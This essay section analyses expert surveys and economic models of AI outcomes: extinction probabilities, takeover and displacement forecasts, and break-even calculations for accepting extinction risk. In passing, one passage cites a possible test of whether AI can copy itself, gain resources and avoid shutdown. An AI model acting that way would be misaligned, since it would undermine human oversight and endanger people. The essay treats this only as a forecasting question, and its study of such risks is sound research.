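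Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

Subtracting the average probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes from 100% leaves 91%, but 18 of those percentage points are for outcomes that are bad on balance. The categories also don't specify who is in control or whether people are still biologically human, so two researchers who both expected everyone to upload their minds to computers could put that future at opposite ends of the scale.

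The neutral category is hard to interpret. On another question, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines vastly better than humans at every profession would exist within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence. It would be strange if such machines made little difference to humanity. Some respondents may have meant that large benefits and harms would cancel out. Others may not have known what to expect and split 100% evenly among the five categories, which would also put 20% on neutral.

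Between 2016 and 2023 the median for "extremely good" fell from 20% to 10%, while the median for "extremely bad" stayed at 5%. Grace ran another survey in 2024. In October 2025 she wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods that the results were "coming soon", and in May 2026 the FAQ was still the newest post on AI Impacts' blog. The 2023 figures are therefore best read as a record of what respondents thought at the time. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but AI has since solved such a problem.

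### Whether the questions bias the answers

Besides the five-way split, each respondent answered one of three questions, chosen at random by AI Impacts, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
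| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so the answer about loss of control should not be higher than the answer about AI advances in general. Naming a specific cause may have made disaster easier to imagine, as in the unpacking effect. Wording mattered even more in the questions about timing. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation only by 2116.

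Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to an AI survey in 2023 after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected that respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully, and said he would rather fund research that assesses each risk and benefit.

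The objection about the assumption is a good reason to quote the five-way results only with their condition. But the assumption applies to good outcomes as well as bad ones, so it shouldn't bias the results toward either.

The results further support his complaint about framing. When respondents divided probability among five outcomes, with extinction as an example of the "extremely bad" one, they gave that outcome an average of 9%. When they were asked only about extinction or disempowerment, the averages were between 14% and 19%. The five-way question covers every kind of extremely bad outcome and assumes that the technology arrives, so its average should, if anything, have been higher. Some respondents may have counted disempowerment as only "on balance bad", but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The medians changed much less, so a typical answer of about 5% is more robust than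 any of the averages.

Other critics objected to the survey's questions or its sample. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the extinction questions didn't describe how AI might cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face told Scientific American that the survey had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and that junior researchers might be more likely to reply. But seniority made little difference to the answers. Of all respondents, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations.

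Some critics also suspected that people already worried about AI were more likely to reply, or that the survey's funders, who include supporters of effective altruism, had influenced it. Grace replies that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Researchers who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. This is strong evidence that a small group of worried researchers did not produce the result, but weaker evidence that 5% is a considered estimate, because people who have hardly thought about a danger may choose it just because it is a small round number. Grace treats the figures as rough guesses that should prompt more careful study.

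Who is surveyed can affect the answers far more than how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who came to an event about AI risk at Harvard. Their average answer beforehand was 50.5% on a question adapted from the first one in the table above. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a forecasting survey in which three-quarters of the respondents gave more than a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Many of them were junior AI professionals who expected machines to surpass people soon.

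Grace and colleagues report that a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors found 72% optimistic about where AI will end up and 17% pessimistic. People who attend an evening event about AI risk are probably more worried than average, and people who build AI for a living may be reluctant to think it dangerous. AI Impacts' sample is much larger and less self-selected than the Harvard one, but it represents only people who publish AI research.

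### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

LEAP, the expert panel cited earlier for its forecasts of AGI dates, provides more recent figures. It began in 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, who answer new questions roughly every month. For the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the organisers asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population (over 800 million people today) within five years.

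Panellists had to imagine two different worlds. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
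|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 10% in the last column could be higher or lower than the chance of an existential catastrophe. It includes disasters that kill a billion people but from which humanity recovers. It leaves out an AI takeover that kills few people, a permanent dictatorship, and anything after 2100. The remaining 90% is the chance of avoiding mass death this century, which is a much weaker condition than keeping humanity's long-run prospects intact.

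Experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. With rapid progress, the median was 15% by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%, which would make the total roughly 7%. Subtracting the risk from AI leaves about 5% for all other causes in both scenarios. This calculation from medians is rough, but it suggests experts do not expect rapid progress to make pandemics or nuclear war much less likely to kill a tenth of humanity.

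In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to meet the threshold. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%.

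Another question in the wave concerns a future that could be bad without mass death. China and Russia are currently the only authoritarian states among the world's ten largest economies. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will become authoritarian by 2040. Such a change can be reversed, so this isn't a forecast of permanent lock-in, but AI could make a return to democracy harder.

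### The good future that the median expert expects

The organisers turned to AI's benefits in the tenth wave, in June and July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects American life expectancy to rise from 79 years in 2023 to 95 in 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and to 85 if it is slow.

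This is a modest change for a world in which machines equal the best humans at everything by 2030. American life expectancy rose by about 13 years in the 77 years from 1946 to 2023. Forecasters expect it to rise by 16 years over the next 77 in the rapid scenario, and by only 6 in the slow one. Amodei thinks AI might double the human lifespan to about 150 years within a decade. Kurzweil expects that, starting in the early 2030s, medical progress will add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy for each year that passes.

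So the median expert's non-catastrophic future does not include radical enhancement, at least for most people. The wave's questions covered disease, lifespan, economic growth, the value of AI to its users and life satisfaction, but not brain implants, genetic enhancement or uploading, so lifespan is the nearest available evidence. An average also doesn't show whether a small minority is enhanced. If 99% of people lived to 85 and the other 1% lived to 1,000, life expectancy would be about 94. The forecast is also for "period" life expectancy, which applies the death rates of a single year to a whole life. A child born in 2100 would live longer than that if death rates kept falling.

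The economic forecasts are similarly restrained. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades, and gives a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. An economy doubles in about 14 years at 5% growth, compared with 35 years at 2%. For poorer economies the median forecast is close to 6%, only slightly more than they achieved in the 2000s. Some panellists thought robots would bring factories back to rich countries, closing off the usual way for poor countries to develop.

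Experts expect large health benefits for the poor. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median forecast for 2050 is 1.65 million deaths with slow AI progress and 500,000 with rapid progress. Many panellists doubted that new drugs would make the main difference, because these diseases persist largely through poverty and weak health systems.

Forecasters expect people in 2040 to be about as satisfied with their lives as they are now. In a Gallup poll that asks people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, the global average was 5.44 in 2025. Most of the median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, whatever the speed of AI progress, and none exceeded 6.1. Panellists pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had barely moved the average. Some also feared that AI would enrich only a few people or leave many without a purpose.

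Lives could improve even if the score stayed flat. Gallup's scale runs from the worst to the best possible life as each person imagines it, so people who learn that much better lives are possible may rate the same life lower. The forecast also ends in 2040, before most of the expected gains in lifespan.

An earlier wave, in April and May 2026, covered the size of AI's effects. Panellists used the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI will be at level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That leaves 65% for level 8 or below, where Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal technology" would fall. The scale measures importance, not benefit, so the 11% could include both human extinction and a world of enhanced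 people.

In a survey, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public said AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years would be positive. These are shares of people, not probabilities. Even the optimistic groups expected some losses. For example, 68.4% of experts thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

Forecasters may not have fully imagined the rapid scenario. If machines could do every job better than the best humans by 2030, it is hard to see why rich economies would grow by only 5% twenty years later, unless laws, energy shortages or slow adoption held them back. Experts may have good reasons to expect such obstacles, but they may also have started from present trends and adjusted too little, as people do when they estimate the later steps of a long argument.

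### What the 23% for rapid progress means

An overall risk estimate would also require the probability of each scenario. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced, from LEAP's early results, that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. But the organisers had asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for progress by then. Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) that this is a different question from how probable each scenario is.

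Forecasting what share of a panel will call AI progress rapid is different from giving the probability of rapid progress. Suppose an expert is certain that AI in 2030 will fall between the moderate and rapid scenarios, and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. The expert should answer 23%. So should an expert who sees a 23% chance that every panellist will call it rapid and a 77% chance that none will. The same answer can therefore come from an expert who is certain about the future or from one who is very unsure.

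The criticism was correct, and the institute now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Because these vote shares aren't probabilities, they shouldn't be used to combine the waves into an overall risk. If they were probabilities, moderate progress would have the remaining 49%, and if its risk of catastrophe lay between the slow scenario's 2% and the rapid scenario's 10%, the overall risk by 2100 would be between about 4% and 8%. The criticism doesn't affect the conditional forecasts themselves.

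### Sceptics and worried experts in 2023

Large surveys measure disagreement but don't test whether discussion would reduce it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues followed up with an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

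The project recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism community suggested the concerned participants. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing with the other side, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The two groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median forecast for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. As before, "existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. Participants in each group summarised the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the gap. They found no test that would soon resolve the disagreement. The best one was whether evaluators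 would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but it was likely to close only about 5% of the gap.

Some estimates of catastrophe fell for reasons that had little to do with expecting a better future. The most pessimistic participant went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers in which people don't immediately die out, and then put about 10% on a takeover without extinction. This participant became more optimistic under this definition of catastrophe, but didn't think people were any more likely to keep control.

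Rosenberg and colleagues also asked both groups about a full range of outcomes by 2100, at one participant's suggestion. They defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They defined well-being as the average life rating, from 0 to 10, in the median country, then Bolivia, at 5.7.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
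|---|---|---|
| People deliberately use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| AI or its users halve the population, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being above 8 | 38% | 13.5% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being from 4 to 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being below 4, mainly through misuse | 2% | 4% |
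| Powerful AI in use, well-being below 4, mainly through AI itself | 1% | 2.5% |
| Powerful AI developed but not widely used | 4% | 20.4% |
| Powerful AI not developed | 12% | 10% |
| Other | 4% | 1% |

The people most worried about extinction also gave a higher probability to the best outcome, average well-being above 8. Their median was almost three times the sceptics'. The highest national average in the 2023 *World Happiness Report* was Finland's, at 7.8. Among the four rows in which powerful AI is in use and the population has not halved, the best outcome has about 75% of the concerned group's probability and 30% of the sceptics'. These shares are rough because medians don't add up exactly, and each comes from at most 11 people.

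The concerned participants expected AI to become extremely powerful, with effects that would be either extremely good or extremely bad. The sceptics expected a smaller change. Some thought that AI would remain a tool, that people or other AI systems would keep it under control, or that high costs and deliberate decisions would stop it from spreading. People with a high p(doom) can therefore also see a substantial chance of something close to utopia, while people with a low p(doom) can have only modest hopes for the future.

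They also disagreed about explosive growth. The concerned group gave a median 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, compared with 2% among the sceptics. Across both groups, 10 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four saw no difference. One concerned participant, under the pseudonym Vincent, gave a 60% risk of catastrophe with explosive growth and 14% without it, reasoning that an AI that could produce such growth would also be powerful enough to be dangerous. Another, called Stella, gave 1% with it and 20% without it. Stella reasoned that explosive growth would mean people had already learned to control very powerful systems, because the question counted only production under human control.

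### Severe harm over a thousand years

The groups seemed much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues extended the period to 1,000 years and combined the six worst outcomes (extinction by any of the three routes, a halved population, and either kind of very low well-being). The median probability that none of these outcomes would happen was 60% in the concerned group and 70% among the sceptics, which leaves 40% and 30% for severe harm.

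| When one of the six outcomes happens | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group expected nearly all of the danger to come before 2100, while the sceptics expected most of it to come later. The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to almost 40%, although their direct answer implied 30%, so splitting the question into periods may explain part of even the remaining difference between the groups.

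The groups were worried about different things, which makes their agreement less reassuring. In the first table, extinction makes up about two-thirds of the concerned group's probability for these six outcomes by 2100, but less than 1% of the sceptics'. Most of the sceptics' probability is for outcomes in which people survive but live badly, so their 0.12% for existential catastrophe does not imply near-certainty of a good future. Several sceptics called the risks from AI worryingly high.

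### When AI displaces humans, and what that means

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when, if ever, participants would agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". To count, AI would have to hold at least as much power over people as people held over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

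The 405-year gap is surprising, since both groups gave about a 90% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100. The sceptics said that after AI had mastered 95% of important tasks, people might still be needed for a long list of others, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also expected robots to improve more slowly than software, and thought that AI would need physical abilities to gain power over resources.

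Part of the gap could also come from the question's wording. When the Forecasting Research Institute published a summary, one reader asked whether "displaced" covered people who slowly enhance themselves until they become artificial intelligences, people who follow AI advisers that truly represent their interests, or people who carefully choose AI successors. Some of the sceptics gave more weight to a similar possibility, that humans and AI "co-evolve and gradually merge", which they said did not fit the forecasting questions cleanly.

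Two sceptics who expect the same physical events, including people merging with AI by 2200, could still give different answers. One who considers the merged beings human would answer "never", while one who considers them AI would answer 2200. The table of outcomes has the same problem, because a merged civilisation could count as powerful AI with high well-being, as "other", or as extinction if its members no longer qualified as human. The study therefore shows that some sceptics took merging seriously, but gives no usable probability for it.

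Participants also said that displacement wouldn't necessarily be bad. A date for displacement could mark either an AI takeover or people willingly handing power to something better. The question would be more useful if it separated who holds power from what those in power are made of.

### A market on why things might turn out well

One prediction market does give a price to a route that begins with enhancement. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, Yudkowsky created *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, which lists possible reasons for a good result. These were some of the prices in March 2026:

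| Reason for an "okay" outcome | Price |
|---|---|
| Training an AI on human data to be kind simply works | 17% |
| Ordinary alignment methods prove easier than Yudkowsky expects | 15% |
| AI does the alignment research for people | 13% |
| A new kind of AI, much easier to align, overtakes deep learning | 9% |
| AI develops gradually enough for people to learn as they go | 8% |
| A worldwide halt lasts until human augmentation, uploading or something similar makes humanity safe | 7% |
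| A long delay and a tremendous effort solve alignment first | 5% |
| An AI that nobody could align happens to want a good universe | 3% |

The prices of all the options add up to about 100%, so each price is the probability of that option given an okay outcome. The prices don't show how likely traders think an okay outcome is. If that chance is 50%, a price of 7% for a halt followed by enhancement implies a 3.5% chance that this route brings about an okay outcome. If it is 20%, the figure is 1.4%.

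The 7% is also not the share of good futures that contain enhanced people, because enhancement could follow any of the other routes, for example if aligned AI develops the technology. The 7% option also covers unspecified alternatives to augmentation and uploading. It is closest to Yudkowsky and Soares's plan to halt AI and make people smarter first. Traders gave a combined 53% to four routes in which alignment turns out to be manageable without a halt (the first three in the table and gradual development).

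Small differences between the prices mean little. Yudkowsky included a joke option, which pays out if reality is "very impressed" by how many separate ways to succeed somebody has listed. That can't cause a good outcome, but in March 2026 the option was priced at 3%, as high as the one in which an unaligned AI happens to want a good universe.

An okay outcome must achieve "at least 20% of the maximum attainable cosmopolitan value", and people now alive must not die or suffer some other awful fate. The maximum is what humanity could achieve with a superintelligence that did what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. This is a demanding standard. In the model with five independent factors described earlier, only 6% of the futures in which people survive would reach 20% of the best feasible value. A rich and peaceful civilization that never spread beyond Earth might fail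 if value keeps growing with the number of happy lives.

This standard is also the main reason the market may never resolve. Somebody would have to know the best possible use of every galaxy within reach, and then judge whether humanity was on course to achieve a fifth of that value. People who disagree about population ethics could judge the same world differently. Nobody would be left to resolve the market if AI killed everyone. If the outcome is good, several of the listed reasons may have contributed, but the question requires choosing one.

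Traders also have little reason to wait for the market to close. It appears to close in 2200, and at a 5% annual return elsewhere, 100 units of play money paid out that year are worth about 0.02 units today. Anyone who wants a profit sooner has to guess how other traders will change their minds, which may have little to do with how humanity will survive.

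## What the probabilities are used for

Anyone who has to decide whether to build, delay or forgo advanced AI needs the probability of good outcomes as well as the probability of extinction. Suppose two people both put the probability of extinction at 10%. One expects that if humanity survives, people will live much as they do today but be slightly richer, while the other expects them to live for a thousand years. These two people have good reason to choose differently. Forgoing AI also has a downside, since everyone now alive will then die of other causes.

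### A break-even example

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a person with 40 years left cares only about how long they live. Advanced AI kills them at once with probability p, and otherwise gives them Y years. They should accept the risk only if

(1 − p) × Y > 40

The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 40/Y. If survivors get 56 years, the limit is 29%. That gain of 16 years matches the rise in American life expectancy that LEAP's median expert forecasts by 2100 under rapid AI progress. If survivors get 1,000 years, the limit is 96%. If survivors have a 10% chance of getting 1,000 years and otherwise get 56, they average about 150 years, and the limit is about 73%.

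| Chance that survivors get 1,000 years instead of 56 | Highest acceptable risk | The same, if each year counts 3% less than the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29% | 14% |
| 1% | 39% | 14% |
| 10% | 73% | 16% |
| 50% | 92% | 23% |
| 100% | 96% | 30% |

In the middle column, the acceptable risk depends largely on the probability of radical enhancement. Raising that probability from zero to 10% adds 44 percentage points to the acceptable risk, and raising it from 10% to 100% adds only 23 more. But this holds only for people who value distant years almost as much as near ones. At a 3% discount rate, 1,000 years are worth 43% more than 40 years, so the acceptable risk is only 30% even if radical enhancement is certain.

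### Jones's model of growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster economic growth. He did the first calculation out of curiosity, according to *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, where he is a senior fellow.

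In his simplest model, each year of running the AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of ending the world. Society chooses how many years to run it. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as

risk × value of a year of life < growth

with the value of life measured in years of consumption. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times the average person's consumption. A 1% risk therefore costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. A 2% risk costs 12%, so society should switch the AI off immediately. Jones calls these risk figures "completely made up", but they show how sensitive the answer is.

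As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money, so the risk of running the AI eventually outweighs the benefit. How soon this happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same benefit. With a 1% annual risk of extinction, society should then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a total extinction risk of 4%.

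This sharp change occurs because wellbeing has a ceiling when γ is above 1, which even infinite consumption can't lift anyone past. Jones tests this in a second model, where a "singularity" makes consumption infinite overnight. AI can also halve the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The risk is now taken only once, at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year.

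| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 2 or 3, going from 10% growth to infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk by at most a couple of percentage points, while doubling lifespans raises it by more than 20. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as existential risk, because both change the chance of being alive. He discounts the future at 1% a year on top of the 1% death rate, so a lifetime of equally good years is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. Doubling lifespans halves the death rate, which raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A 25% risk of death cancels that gain, since 0.75 × 67 is 50. The limits of 26.5% to 30% in the table are this 25% plus a little for the extra wealth.

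Jones treats longer lives as certain if AI doesn't kill everyone. If survivors had only a 10% chance of living longer, the 25% would fall to about 3%. The probability of life extension therefore matters in his model too, although the extension he assumes is much smaller than 1,000 years.

### Why Growiec and Prettner accept so much less risk

The decision tree that Growiec and Prettner use to define doom also feeds a welfare calculation. They compare a world in which people keep control and consumption grows by 1.75% a year with one in which AI takes over. If that AI is aligned, growth accelerates. If it is misaligned, everyone dies. They then ask what probability of misalignment a planner acting for humanity would tolerate, and, separately, how late a certain extinction would have to come for the faster growth to be worth it. These are their results for 30% growth and a 3% discount rate:

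| γ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | 20 years after the takeover |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

They consider values above 1 the most realistic. A planner who refuses a 0.3% risk today would accept certain extinction in 196 years because, at a 3% discount rate, everything that happens after 196 years has only 0.28% of the weight of the whole future, which makes the two losses equally bad for this planner. (Their text gives the 0.28% as 0.0028%, which is a slip.) Anyone who finds that choice absurd has reason to object to the discount rate.

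The tiny limits also depend on how good life is assumed to be now. In Growiec and Prettner's formula, life has no value when consumption falls to a bare minimum, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. This puts the value of present life so close to the formula's maximum that faster growth can hardly raise it. With γ at 1.5, a year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses 6. Setting present consumption at 16 times the minimum would reproduce Jones's figure and raise the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

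This calculation leaves out longer lives, which make the biggest difference in Jones's model. So the 0.28% is weak evidence that people should refuse any risk above it. Growiec and Prettner's main recommendation, to spend far more on AI safety, is much more robust, because even a planner who accepts a 16% risk would pay a great deal to reduce it to 5%.

### Bostrom's argument about people now alive

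Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, focuses on longer lives. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette, because the patient will die without the operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that cured ageing could save most of those still alive when it arrives.

His first calculation has the same form as the break-even example. People have about 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, they would live about another 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence would then raise life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97%. If survivors got only 60 more years, the limit would be 33%. The 97% limit therefore holds only if survivors are certain to get radical life extension, and the earlier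 sections give reasons to doubt that it would come quickly.

The choice between launching now and never launching is also too simple, since waiting could make AI safer. Bostrom's next model includes this option. Each year of delay lowers the risk by some percentage of its current level, but some people die in the meantime. It is worth waiting as long as the risk of catastrophe is falling faster than people are dying. These are some of the best delays, in a model without discounting:

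| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Delays are short when progress is very fast, because the danger soon passes. Unless the initial risk is extreme, they are also short when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little. In the middle row, the best policy is to launch once the risk has fallen to about 19%.

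Bostrom then adds other considerations to the case with a 20% initial risk and a 10% yearly reduction. A 3% discount rate lengthens the best delay from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best delay falls to zero. If people also value each extra year of life somewhat less than the last, it rises again to about a year.

The model probably exaggerates the harm of short delays. Bostrom assumes that 1 person in 40 dies each year, which gives people an average of 40 more years but would mean 200 million deaths a year. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the population. Most people alive now are young enough to wait a decade. With the actual death rate, the best delay in the same case without discounting would be about 11 years instead of 8 months, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. The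 delay would be a little shorter than that because today's population will die faster as it ages.

Bostrom expects waiting to be most useful after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it, because researchers could then test the real system and use it to help with their work. He assumes that risk would fall at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. Under these assumptions, the best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years. He sums up this policy of developing the system quickly and then pausing before release as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice to develop quickly depends on the rapid early fall in risk, for which he gives plausible reasons but no measurements.

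He also warns that a badly designed pause could do harm by pushing research into military programmes or becoming a permanent ban. He most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, but he notes that such leads are currently a few months long.

Jones's models don't include the option of delaying AI, though he acknowledges that it may be best to delay it until people can't make it any safer. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses. In August 2025, Houlden corrected an error in the code and found that some pauses were worthwhile after all.

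### Lives that are better, worse or unequal

A count of years doesn't measure their quality, so Bostrom multiplies the years by a quality weight. If survivors get 60 years that are twice as good as present ones, the acceptable risk rises from 33% to 67%. With 1,400 years, the same doubling raises it only from 97% to 99%, because the extra years alone already put the limit near 100%. Lower quality reduces the acceptable risk. In the break-even example, 56 years at half the present quality are worth 28 ordinary years, so no risk of death would be acceptable.

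Bostrom's weights are always positive, which excludes futures worse than death. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter argued that such futures are a typical result of nearly successful alignment, since powerful people could align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Even a small chance of such a future matters if lives are long. Suppose survivors have a 10% chance of 1,000 good years and otherwise live 56 ordinary years. Adding a 5% chance of 1,000 years as bad as ordinary life is good lowers the acceptable risk from 73% to 59%.

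An average also doesn't show who gets the extra years. The break-even limit is 73% whether everyone has a one-in-ten chance of living to 1,000 or one person in ten is certain to. Another commenter pointed out that Bostrom's first calculation would also justify killing 97% of people so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only when life expectancy rises and doesn't make a 97% risk "acceptable". He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. This is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it means the 97% figure can't guide policy.

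### Future generations

Bostrom's paper takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, extinction is bad because eight billion people would die, and the loss of future generations doesn't make it worse. Several commenters thought that leaving out future people removed the main reason to be careful. One reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. The longer delay would reduce life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008 and the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. So even a modest concern for future generations largely removes the case for hurrying.

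Bostrom answered that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct overall. He treats it as one voice in a "moral parliament" and thinks it useful to work out what follows from each view. He left an analysis that includes future generations for later work, and noted that his 2003 paper found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the new paper as mostly an argument for rushing, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he would have more to gain from speed than most people.

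Jones does count future generations. If AI brings only wealth and γ is above 1, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as people give the distant future more weight. But if AI also halves the death rate, a very low discount rate can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because the birth rate stays the same while fewer people die, so the population grows faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling lifespans doubles the population and justifies a risk of up to 50%. Both results depend on treating a larger population as a benefit that can make up for a chance of having no descendants.

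Jones recognises that his models treat a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people think extinction is worse. One reason, given by Growiec and Prettner, is that a family or a society can recover from individual deaths by having children, but nobody can recover from extinction.

### Who accepts the risk

A superintelligence launched by one company would expose everyone to the risk, and people couldn't refuse it the way a patient can refuse surgery. Bostrom replies that people can study the consequences of a decision without settling who should make it, and that the real decision will probably not come from an ideal or fully legitimate process. This explains why he left consent out, but it doesn't answer the objection that a risk worth taking for oneself may be wrong to impose on others.

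People would also choose different risks for themselves. Jones finds that the poor should accept more danger for growth than the rich, because extra consumption is worth more to the poor. Bostrom adds that the old and the sick gain most from an early launch, while the young and healthy can wait. Giving priority to the worst-off therefore favours launching sooner in his model, provided they receive the benefits.

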